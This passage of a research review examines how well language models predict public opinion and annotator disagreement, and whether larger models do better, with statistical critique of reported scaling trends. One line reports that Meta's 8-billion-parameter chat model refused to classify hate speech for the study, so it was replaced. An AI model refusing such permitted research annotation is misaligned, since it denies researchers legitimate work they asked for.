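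Weighted kappa measures individual agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. Changing the prompt raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, although only seven of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The Wasserstein distance, which compares overall distributions, changed clearly in 17 comparisons and fell in 15 of them, indicating a closer match.

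Both exceptions were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the federal oversight question. Averaged over the positions of the party information, the formal prompt raised its kappa by 0.046 but also increased its distance from the real distribution by 0.036 (95 percent confidence interval 0.008 to 0.066). That increase is modest, since the distance under the original prompt was 0.37. The same rewording brought the other two models closer to the real distribution.

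Weighted kappa can rise even when a model's errors get larger. It is 1 minus the ratio of the actual squared error to the squared error expected if the predictions were paired at random with people's labels. More varied predictions raise the expected error, and kappa rises if the expected error grows by a larger proportion than the actual error. The actual error increased in 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, including the averaged comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

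The other exception shows the conflict more clearly. With party identification listed last, the formal prompt raised Claude's kappa by 0.078 and reduced its average error on individuals by 0.044, but increased its distributional distance by 0.038. The changes in error and distance both narrowly missed significance after correction. Huang and Lee have shown that accuracy on individuals can conflict with matching the distribution, but only in one model and on one question.

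### Representativeness and near-uniform answers

An early result seemed to show that small models reflect public opinion better than large ones. Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models and read off the token probabilities. Their representativeness score for one question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's, and N is the number of options. They averaged this over all the questions, so a perfect match would score 1.

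Four of the nine models were base models, two from each of two developers. OpenAI's ada has 350 million parameters and its davinci has 175 billion. AI21 Labs' j1-grande has 17 billion and its j1-jumbo has 178 billion. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the smaller model scored higher in both pairs, by 0.814 to 0.804 and by 0.809 to 0.805. With the options in their original order, ada still scored higher than davinci, but j1-jumbo scored slightly higher than j1-grande for most demographic groups.

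A model can get a high score of this kind without knowing anything about public opinion. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A model that gives each option 25 percent is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from that split and scores 0.83, while a model that puts all its probability on the most popular answer is at a distance of 1 and scores 0.67. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, which helps explain why it scored just 0.682 with shuffled options.

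Suh and colleagues later tested this baseline on about 500 of the same questions. Equal probabilities gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178, and Llama-2-7B, prompted to answer as members of various groups, did barely better at 0.173. A random sample of real respondents scored 0.031.

Near-uniform answers can also make a model seem to represent one group better than another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from a census survey and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After averaging, the base models' answers were almost uniform, whatever the model's size, so models seemed to match best the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The same pattern appeared on the polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. More recently, Liu and colleagues found that when OLMo-3.1-32B was not told to imitate any country, the percentages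 it stated matched Mongolia second best of the 66 countries and regions, because Mongolians' answers were nearly uniform.

This may explain ada's lead, but the evidence is incomplete. Before they averaged over option orders, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small models' answers were less uniform than large models', because small models strongly favoured the option labelled "A". Santurkar and colleagues used only one shuffled order for each question, which would not remove that bias from individual answers.

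Santurkar and colleagues also prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 demographic groups, and kept the best of three prompts for each question. Davinci beat ada on every group, which is a better reason to doubt that ada had learned to reflect public opinion. In the AI21 pair, though, the smaller model led on 21 of the 22 groups, by about 0.01 or less. The scores therefore showed no consistent effect of size, and they are now mainly of historical interest because these base models date from 2020 and 2021.

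## Does a larger model predict disagreement among annotators better?

Larger models usually predict disagreement among annotators better, but the gain is modest and almost disappears on the items that people dispute most. The main evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who tested five model sizes on five datasets. Larger models generally predicted the majority label better, and on four of the datasets they also generally predicted the split among annotators better. On the fifth, where annotators labeled whether a comment contains a negative emotion, larger models predicted the split worse.

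### Datasets, models and prompts

In the Gab Hate Corpus, annotators judged whether posts from the social network Gab were hate speech. In HelpSteer2, they compared chatbot answers for helpfulness. In GoEmotions, they labeled the emotions in Reddit comments, and Ni and colleagues turned these labels into three yes-or-no datasets, one each for whether a comment contains a positive emotion, a negative one, or an ambiguous one such as surprise.

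The team kept only items with at least four annotators, to limit the effect of careless mistakes. From each dataset they took a random subset of 1,000 items and a high-disagreement subset of 200. An item counted as high-disagreement if at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of its total, disagreed with the majority label. The team scored this subset only by DistAlign, the average gap between predicted and actual shares, because a majority label means little when people split almost evenly.

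At each size, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, the team compared an ordinary chat model trained with RLHF with a reasoning model built on the same base model. The team calls the reasoning models RLVR models, but only the largest, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with RLVR. DeepSeek made the four smaller ones by training existing models on R1's written answers. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models descend from Meta's Llama, the 14- and 32-billion ones descend from Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest pair is DeepSeek's own.

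Every prompt contained the dataset's annotation guidelines and told the model to consider how people might read the item differently. The three reasoning settings were ordinary models answering immediately, ordinary models answering after chain-of-thought reasoning, and reasoning models. Half the prompts also included five solved examples. For hate speech, these were items that 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of annotators had labelled yes. The model either stated a percentage or labelled the item ten times. This made 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 set-ups, although the team skipped repeated sampling for the largest models because of its cost.

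### Thirty correlations for each measure

Ni and colleagues measured the effect of size by correlating the five models' scores with the logarithm of their parameter counts. They used only stated percentages, which had predicted disagreement better than sampling. On HelpSteer2, for example, the ordinary models answering immediately without examples had VarCorr scores of 0.043, 0.147, 0.172, 0.171 and 0.183, from smallest to largest, which gives a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

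Each measure has 30 such correlations, one for each combination of five datasets, three reasoning settings, and prompts with or without examples. Because lower DistAlign scores are better, the team reversed the sign of its correlations so that a positive correlation always means larger models did better.

| Measure | Positive correlations (of 30) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label F1 | 26 | 86.7% |
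| VarCorr | 22 | 73.3% |
| DistAlign | 21 | 70.0% |
| DistAlign, high-disagreement subset | 17 | 56.7% |

If size made no difference, about 15 of the 30 would be positive by chance, so 17 is weak evidence that size helps. The next table gives the lowest and highest of the six correlations for each dataset.

| Dataset | F1 | VarCorr | DistAlign | DistAlign, high-disagreement subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
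| Hate speech | 0.24 to 0.80 | −0.35 to 0.46 | −0.40 to 0.49 | −0.38 to 0.86 |
| Helpfulness | −0.81 to 0.95 | 0.65 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.80 | −0.67 to 0.40 |
| Positive emotion | −0.30 to 0.83 | −0.06 to 0.79 | 0.43 to 0.70 | −0.29 to 0.85 |
| Negative emotion | −0.15 to 0.69 | −0.71 to −0.17 | −0.57 to −0.20 | −0.82 to 0.87 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.33 to 0.86 | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.93 | −0.11 to 0.67 |

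Ni and colleagues conclude that model size may help more with predicting majority labels than with predicting disagreement. On the random subsets, that difference comes entirely from the negative emotions dataset. Without it, 22 of the remaining 24 correlations are positive for VarCorr, and 21 of 24 for both DistAlign and F1. On the high-disagreement subset, the result is weaker even without that dataset, with only 14 of the other 24 correlations positive.

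### Average scores at each size

A correlation shows the direction of a trend but not how much performance changes. The following table shows the team's scores at each model size, averaged over all five datasets and six kinds of prompt.

| Measure | 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| VarCorr (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
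| DistAlign (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| DistAlign, high-disagreement subset (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement in predicting disagreement comes between 8 and 14 billion parameters. After that the scores level off, and they slip back at 671 billion. Many of the positive correlations therefore reflect how poorly the smallest model did, and they are no reason to expect further gains from a very large model. (By active parameters, DeepSeek's models would not be the largest in the series.)

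The scores in the bottom row, for the high-disagreement subset, are worse than they look. The share of annotators who said yes to each item in this subset is between a third and two thirds, so a program that ignored the text and always answered "50 percent" would be off by at most 0.167 on average. Only five of the 150 scores that the team reports for stated percentages on this subset are better than that. Prompted models of every size were too confident about items that split people nearly evenly.

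### The exception: negative emotions

On negative emotions, all six size correlations for VarCorr are negative, and so are all six for DistAlign on the random subset. Ni and colleagues report this as statistically significant negative scaling. But the VarCorr scores without solved examples do not fall steadily with size.

| Setting | 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B | 671B | Size correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
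| Ordinary model, answering at once | 0.282 | 0.344 | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.208 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 0.256 | 0.374 | 0.389 | 0.379 | 0.246 | −0.30 |
| Reasoning model | 0.301 | 0.419 | 0.398 | 0.332 | 0.206 | −0.70 |

In all three rows, performance follows an inverted U, improving up to 14 or 32 billion parameters and reaching its lowest point at 671 billion. With only five models, DeepSeek's low scores are enough to make each correlation negative. Those scores could reflect DeepSeek's training rather than its size.

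DeepSeek-V3 still predicted which comments most people would call negative about as well as the other models did, as its F1 score in the previous section showed, but it did not predict which comments people would disagree about. The decline also occurs only on the random subset. On the most disputed comments, three of the six correlations are positive and three are negative.

Ni and colleagues say they cannot explain why larger models do better on only some tasks, or why solved examples help on only some.

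### How examples and reasoning change the sign

Adding the five solved examples reverses the sign of the correlation with model size in 16 of 60 cases, including 7 of the 15 cases for the high-disagreement subset.

When examples reverse the correlation with model size, the change often comes from the smallest model. On the most disputed negative-emotion comments, examples cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average gap from 0.296 to 0.188, while DeepSeek-V3's grew slightly, from 0.282 to 0.305, and the correlation went from 0.20 to −0.82. On hate speech, examples lowered the small model's VarCorr from 0.283 to 0.111, and the correlation rose from −0.35 to 0.28. Both results are for ordinary models answering immediately. In one case the reversal came from the largest model, DeepSeek-R1. Examples cut its F1 on HelpSteer2 from 0.72 to about 0.45, which changed the correlation from 0.73 to −0.81.

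Examples did not help overall. They improved VarCorr in 45 percent of 75 comparisons and DistAlign in 41 percent. They improved both measures in 80 percent of cases on hate speech, but widened the average gap every time on HelpSteer2.

The reasoning setting matters most on the high-disagreement subset. There, the correlation with model size is positive in 8 of 10 cases for reasoning models, 6 of 10 for ordinary models answering directly, and 3 of 10 for ordinary models using chain of thought. When ordinary models use chain of thought and also see solved examples, the correlation is negative on all five datasets, so a study using only that kind of prompt would have reported inverse scaling throughout.

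### Stated percentages and repeated sampling

How a model was asked for its prediction had a more consistent effect than its size. In 120 comparisons, asking the model to state percentages worked better than sampling its answers repeatedly 95 percent of the time on VarCorr, 92.5 percent on DistAlign and 98.3 percent on the high-disagreement subset, but only 28.3 percent on F1.

The differences are large. Llama-3.3-70B was off by 0.262 on average when it stated percentages for the most disputed hate-speech posts, and by 0.478 when the team counted its labels. On a post that splits people 60 to 40, a model that gives the same label ten times is off by 0.4 if it picks the majority label and by 0.6 if it doesn't. An average near 0.48 suggests that the model gave the same label nearly every time. This is partly because the team asked for the most likely label when sampling, as the previous section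 explained.

Newer models also match annotators' votes more closely when they give a probability for each category than when only their most likely category is counted. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for these probabilities and took the single label from the same answer. Five annotators had labelled each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinion or mixed. The distance from their votes, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.13 to 0.16 for the probabilities and 0.26 to 0.30 for the single label. The probabilities were also closer for all three models on hate-speech comments, but by a smaller margin. Only Qwen3-32B has a published size, so the results don't show whether larger models predict disagreement better.

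### Reasoning models

Ni and colleagues report that reasoning models did significantly worse than ordinary ones where people disagreed most, winning only 18 percent of 50 comparisons. Their scores reproduce this figure if a win means beating the ordinary model both when it uses chain of thought and when it answers directly, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. Reasoning models lost to ordinary models using chain of thought in 39 of the 50 cases, but beat those answering directly in about half.

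Written reasoning is not harmful in itself, since chain of thought improved the ordinary models' predictions on the high-disagreement subset in 70 percent of comparisons. On the random subsets, where people mostly agree, reasoning models had the smaller average gap in 62 percent of comparisons with the two alternatives. Making reasoning models reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely helped, although the same method improves results in mathematics.

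To find out why reasoning models did worse, the team read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. Both prompts had asked the models to consider a range of views, but in 85 percent of the items R1 focused on the guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, one post claimed that technology companies were meeting in secret to steal the 2018 election and called the left desperate to win. R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, whereas V3 reasoned that people on the left might take offence.

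Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one correct answer teaches this habit. That is plausible, but R1 and V3 are a poor test of it. On the most disputed hate-speech posts, R1's average gap was 0.206, against 0.207 for V3 with chain of thought and 0.248 for V3 without it. Across all five datasets, R1 beat V3 with chain of thought in 6 of 10 comparisons on the high-disagreement subset. The reasoning models' losses came mainly from smaller models trained to imitate R1. Considering more viewpoints can also mislead a model. V3 predicted that 60 percent of annotators would call the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hateful and R1 predicted 30 percent, but none of the annotators did.

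### Small models trained on human labels

The team also trained two small encoders, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large, to predict the share of annotators who said yes. An encoder reads a text and outputs a score instead of writing an answer. Both models have fewer than half a billion parameters and were trained on 2,000 labelled items for hate speech, 2,000 for emotions and 1,250 for helpfulness. The table compares the better encoder with the best result from any prompted model.

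| Dataset | VarCorr, better encoder | VarCorr, best prompted model | Size of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.554 | 0.461 | 32B |
| Helpfulness | 0.020 | 0.230 | 671B |
| Positive emotion | 0.336 | 0.274 | 70B |
| Negative emotion | 0.530 | 0.444 | 32B |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.289 | 0.183 | 671B |

The encoders predicted disagreement better than the prompted models on four of the five datasets, even though the comparison favoured the prompted models by using their best result from 30 attempts on the test items. A few thousand items with several human labels each helped more than a thousandfold increase in model size did. No single size was best among the prompted models.

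On the high-disagreement subset, the encoders did best on every dataset except hate speech, but this may have little to do with understanding disagreement. ModernBERT had its smallest average gap, 0.094, on HelpSteer2, where its VarCorr on the random subset was only 0.003. A model that predicted close to 50 percent for every item would also have a small gap and a VarCorr near zero.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, reports that encoders trained on label distributions matched annotators better on disputed comments but worse on unanimous ones. Their scores for ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones were just 0.01 to 0.08 higher than those of a simple baseline that uses only word frequencies. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

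### Comparing sizes within one model family

Learning with Disagreements, a recurring competition in predicting how annotators differ, provides a cleaner test of model size. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one statement follows from another. Teams predicted both the distribution of labels and each annotator's label.

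Sorensen and Choi (2025) won the competition overall with the system described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, which used a 12-billion-parameter base model from Google's Gemma 3 family. To predict an annotator's label, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit, usually 16 to 35. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets and then on the competition data. They also tested four sizes of Gemma 3 without this training. The figures are errors in predicting individual annotators' labels, so lower is better.

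| Dataset | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Trained 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.341 | 0.351 | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Same meaning | 0.308 | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| Follows from | 0.429 | 0.314 | 0.243 | 0.246 | 0.270 |

Larger models almost always did better, and there was no sign of inverse scaling up to 27 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model also predicted the distribution of labels better than the 1-billion one on all four datasets, though only barely on irony. Because the models come from one family, these results are better evidence about size than a comparison of models from several developers would be. But the last two datasets have only 50 test items each. On irony, always guessing the most common label gives an error of 0.316, which only the largest untrained model beat.

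On the two large datasets, irony and sarcasm, training the 12-billion-parameter model improved performance more than moving to 27 billion parameters did. Examples of each annotator's own labels also helped, since performance fell on every dataset when Sorensen and Choi cut the prompt to a single example. The five examples in the study by Ni and colleagues may have helped less reliably because they showed how groups had split on other items rather than how one particular person labels.

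The competition also supports two of the other findings. A team using a small BERT model predicted individual labels better than the winners did on both small datasets, with errors of 0.080 against 0.119 and 0.124 against 0.270. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, found that a method from mathematics did not carry over to this task. They had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, predict each distribution ten times and used a second model to pick the prediction with the soundest reasoning. This was no better overall than taking a single prediction, but averaging the ten predictions reduced the error on all four datasets by roughly 8 to 10 percent.

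### Mid-sized models and later work

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025), a study of TikTok videos, gives more support to the idea that mid-sized models can be best on disputed questions. It tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which also processes images, on 300 posts related to a German state election. Annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political or about the state of Saxony, but disagreed more on whether it was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking. The study ran each model five times and measured the squared gap between its average answer and the annotators'.

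On intolerance, the middle-sized model had the lowest error in both families. The error was 0.37, 0.17 and 0.31 for Gemma at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 0.23, 0.12 and 0.20 for Qwen at 3, 7 and 72 billion. The largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions, which were about entertainment and whether a post was thought-provoking. Among the Gemma models, the middle one was clearly best on entertainment, and the two larger ones performed almost equally well on whether a post was thought-provoking.

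These results are less reliable than those from the competition. The study covers only 300 posts, all removed by TikTok, and gives no margins of error. The team also counted labels from repeated runs, the method that did badly for Ni and colleagues. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25 at worst, so several of these models did worse than a constant answer might have. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen may have done well on intolerance only because it rarely answers yes. It missed 28 percent of the political posts and 44 percent of those about Saxony, far more than the smaller or larger version.

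Work from 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), as its title suggests, extends the contrast between labels and disagreement to emotion judgements. It also proposes ways to bring models' distributions closer to people's. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether one statement follows from another, and counted each model's answer as one annotator's. They tried to get varied answers by changing the generation settings, using different sizes from one model family, and pooling different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also disagreed in ways that people did not.

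*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders across 14 studies. Models agreed much less with a given coder on texts that had divided the other coders, and they also disagreed more with one another there. Disagreement among several models that each give a single label may therefore show which texts are disputed, even if none of them can predict how people would split.

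## How far can a negative correlation with size be trusted?

A negative correlation with size is weak evidence when it comes from only five models. The clearest case so far in subjective annotation is the negative-emotion dataset in the study by Ni and colleagues, where the correlation depends almost entirely on the two models at the largest size, both from DeepSeek. Most of the calculations below are new to this report and use the scores and correlations in that study's tables.

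### How strong a correlation five models need

The usual test of a correlation r across n models uses the statistic

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With five models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level (t above 3.18 or below −3.18). If size had no effect, a correlation that strong would still occur about one time in twenty.

The paper reports 120 correlations, 30 for each of four measures. Of these, 34 are negative, the strongest at −0.82, but none of the 34 is statistically significant. Five positive correlations are significant, three on helpfulness and two on ambiguous emotions. But with 120 tests, chance alone would produce about six significant results, three in each direction. Individually, the correlations are therefore poor evidence that size either helps or harms.

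A real effect also remains possible. When ordinary models judged negative emotions immediately and without solved examples, the correlation between size and VarCorr was −0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.95 to 0.75.

### Pooling thirty settings

For each measure, Ni and colleagues also tested all 30 correlations together with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the correlations by their distance from zero and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. Pooling can reveal a trend too weak to see in any single setting. For VarCorr, 22 of the 30 correlations are positive. If size had no effect and the settings were independent, the chance of 22 or more positive correlations would be about 0.8 percent.

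However, the 30 settings are not independent, because they all use the same five sizes and largely the same models. If DeepSeek's models are bad at judging negative emotions for some reason unrelated to size, they will do badly in all six negative-emotion settings, and that one weakness will produce six negative correlations. Six independent correlations, each equally likely to be positive or negative, would all be negative one time in 64, but six that always share the same sign would all be negative half the time.

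A fairer test keeps the scores at each size together, shuffles the five parameter counts among them, and computes the average correlation for each of the 120 possible arrangements. For VarCorr on negative emotions, the real average over the six settings is −0.41, and nearly half of the arrangements give an average at least that far from zero. The positive trend over all 30 settings is not secure either, since the average correlation for VarCorr is 0.32 and about 36 percent of the arrangements give an average at least that far from zero. With only five sizes, this test could easily miss a real effect.

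A similar problem arises when a model answers the same question many times. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites work in which standard errors that account for this repetition can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it.

On the high-disagreement subset, the pooled result is doubtful even if we treat the settings as independent. Ni and colleagues find 17 positive correlations out of 30 and mark the pooled result as significant at the 5 percent level. The same test on the published correlations gives a p-value of about 0.07 if it allows for a trend in either direction, and about 0.04 if it tests only for a positive one.

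### One model size decides the direction

The VarCorr scores that give the correlation of −0.40 form an inverted U, with a peak of 0.444 at 32 billion parameters and a low of 0.208 at 671 billion. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can't describe this curve, and it would not be negative here without the 671-billion-parameter model.

The 671-billion-parameter model has unusual influence on the fitted line because its size is far from the average. A model's influence grows with the square of that distance, and on a logarithmic axis this model accounts for 62 percent of the total squared distance across the five models.

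The table shows the six VarCorr correlations on negative emotions with DeepSeek's model left out, and with its size taken as the 37 billion parameters active for each token.

| Setting | All five sizes | Without 671B | 671B counted as 37B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answering at once | −0.40 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary model, chain of thought | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning model | −0.70 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
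| Answering at once, with examples | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Chain of thought, with examples | −0.17 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning model, with examples | −0.71 | −0.28 | −0.38 |

Without DeepSeek, five of the six correlations become positive, as do all six for DistAlign on the same dataset, so 11 of the 12 negative correlations depend on the size of one model. When size is measured in active parameters, nine of the 12 become positive and one is almost exactly zero.

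None of this proves that larger models do better on negative emotions. With four models, a correlation of 0.85 is not significant, because it would have to exceed 0.95. The drop at 671 billion parameters may also be real, but the study's two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, share a base model, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

DeepSeek-V3 may not be the largest model in the series by training compute, which is the measure of size that matters here. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would need only 7.8 trillion tokens to match that.

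### Different families and different post-training

The five sizes come from three model families, so most steps up in size also change the developer and the training data.

The models also differ in post-training. Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model refused to classify hate speech, so Ni and colleagues replaced it with Tulu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model. According to a copy of Tulu's model card hosted by the software company Modular, the final stage of its training was RLVR. The smallest "RLHF" model in the study therefore also had RLVR, the kind of training that the study contrasts with RLHF. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3, was post-trained partly on material distilled from an R1 model.

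The reasoning models have the opposite problem, because only the largest was itself trained with RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several rounds of reinforcement learning for this model, with rewards for correct answers and, in the last 400 steps, also for matching human preferences. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that the Qwen-based models were only fine-tuned, on about 800,000 samples. A difference between the models with 70 and 671 billion parameters could therefore come from reinforcement learning instead of size.

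A smaller difference is how the team ran the models. For stated percentages, it set the ordinary models of up to 70 billion parameters to a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness. It ran the DeepSeek models through the company's own service with the recommended settings.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes some of these differences. The table shows how often the larger model did better, out of 30 settings for each measure.

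| Measure | Llama, 8B to 70B | Qwen, 14B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label F1 | 24 | 10 |
| VarCorr | 27 | 22 |
| DistAlign | 28 | 20 |
| DistAlign, high-disagreement subset | 14 | 13 |

In both families, the larger model usually predicted disagreement better on the random subset, but on the high-disagreement subset it did so only about half the time, as expected by chance. The Llama models showed no sign of inverse scaling on negative emotions. The 70-billion-parameter model had the smaller average gap in all six settings and the higher VarCorr in five, and it tied in the sixth. The Qwen models split evenly on both measures.

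The Qwen results also contradict the paper's suggestion that size may help more with majority labels than with disagreement. The larger Qwen model had a lower F1 in 20 of 30 settings. The rule that drops tied predictions from F1 may explain part of this. Under that rule, each model is scored on a slightly different set of items, and a model that often answers "50 percent" is not scored on its hardest cases.

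The fairest of these comparisons is probably between the two Llama reasoning models, because DeepSeek trained both on R1's outputs. They aren't perfectly matched, since the smaller one started from a base model and the larger one from Meta's finished chat model. The larger model did better in all ten settings on both F1 and DistAlign, and in seven on VarCorr. On the high-disagreement subset it did better in five. But this compares only two models, so the ten settings aren't ten independent tests.

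### A subset that rewards hedging

Another reason the results on the high-disagreement subset are hard to interpret is that the prompted models did worse than if they had always answered "50 percent". They were off by 0.244 on average, while the constant answer would be off by at most 0.167, as the previous section explained.

Understanding the text does little to improve a model's DistAlign score on this subset. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every item, with "yes" ahead on half of them. The constant answer has an average gap of 0.1. A model that always identifies the majority answer, but predicts that 90 percent of annotators will choose it, has a gap of 0.3. A weak model can therefore beat a stronger one by predicting near-even splits.

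Something like this may explain the most negative of the 120 correlations, −0.82. It comes from ordinary models that saw five solved examples and judged the most disputed negative-emotion comments at once. On those comments, the 8-billion-parameter model had a much smaller average gap than the 70-billion-parameter model or DeepSeek-V3. With the same prompt on the random subset, the small model's VarCorr was only 0.052, so its predictions contained almost no information about which comments people would dispute, and its average gap was 0.340, the widest of the five.

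The same contrast appears in the averages over all settings. The 8-billion-parameter models had the smallest average gap on the high-disagreement subset, at 0.232, and the largest on the random subset, at 0.280. DeepSeek's models were very close behind on the high-disagreement subset, at 0.234. Hedging is a likely explanation, but it hasn't been proven, because the published tables don't include individual predictions. Either way, a negative correlation on the high-disagreement subset doesn't show that larger models understand disagreement less well.

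### Irregular scaling on other tasks

Scores often change irregularly with scale even when every question has a right answer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested models of different scales. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

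One study plotted performance against a model's error in predicting text rather than its parameter count. Earlier work had found this more reliable, because models with the same error tend to perform about equally well even if their sizes differ. Scaling was still irregular on most tasks.

The shape of a curve also depended on how researchers ran the test. Lourie and colleagues compared results from two teams on ten tasks that both teams had used. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, performance changed direction in one team's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models' prediction errors were too similar. The other team's results covered a wider range, which made the trend visible.

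Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check that a trend holds in their own setting before relying on it. They also note that their data come from only two projects, which may share biases, and that better methods could make scaling more predictable. Their result doesn't measure how often annotation tasks scale badly, but it does mean that a reversal on one dataset is unsurprising and may disappear when the prompt changes. Adding solved examples to the prompt was enough to change the sign of many of the correlations that Ni and colleagues report.

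A correlation with size seems easier to trust when the models share the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work in which a model's error in predicting text corresponded to its capability across changes in scale, design and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The five model sizes in the annotation study were not all pretrained on the same data.

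### Curves that can bend

A straight line or a simple power law can't describe performance that rises and then falls. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that can:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the score or error, x is the size, and the product runs over the bends in the curve. If the constant a is ignored, the formula gives nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Each bend has a position dᵢ, a sharpness fᵢ and a change of slope cᵢ. If the change is large enough, the curve reverses direction. The paper shows that the formula fits and extrapolates double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

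The drawback is that a curve with no bends has three constants to estimate, and each bend adds three more. A curve with one bend therefore has six constants, but five models provide only five points. Many different curves would pass through all five exactly, leaving no points to check them against.

Later work makes the method more general but doesn't remove this limit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula to several inputs, so a single curve could in principle cover both size and training data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from such curves are inherently uncertain and that a single best-fitting curve hides this. It also notes that researchers choose the number of bends by cross-validation. Five points are too few to fit the curve to some and test it well on the others, as cross-validation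 requires.

### What a sound test of size needs

A sound test would use one family of models, with the same training data and post-training at every size. Pythia comes close for base models, but people mostly use post-trained models as annotators, so someone would have to apply the same post-training at each size. Training each size several times with different random seeds would help separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs.

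A study can detect much weaker correlations if it tests more model sizes. The threshold for significance falls from 0.88 with five models to 0.71 with eight, 0.63 with ten and 0.44 with twenty. The sizes should cover a wide range and be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that the result doesn't depend on any single model. Using dense models avoids the question of which parameters to count. A study of mixture-of-experts models would need to vary total and active parameters separately.

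Researchers should choose the prompts and measures in advance, because a study with 120 correlations will contain some striking ones by chance. Every model should be scored on the same items. It should also be compared with a constant answer, for example with

skill = 1 − (model's average gap / constant answer's average gap)

On this measure, a perfect model scores 1 and a program that ignores the text scores 0. On the high-disagreement subset, a prompted model with the average gap of 0.244 would score −0.46 or lower.

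The analysis should treat models rather than settings as the independent observations. It should also account for sampling error. With 1,000 items, a VarCorr near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03, so many of the wins and losses in the within-family table are too small to distinguish from noise. Before reporting a negative trend, researchers should check whether a curve with one bend fits better than a straight line, and whether the trend holds when they leave out each model in turn. A stronger check would be to predict the largest model's score from the smaller models' scores before testing it.

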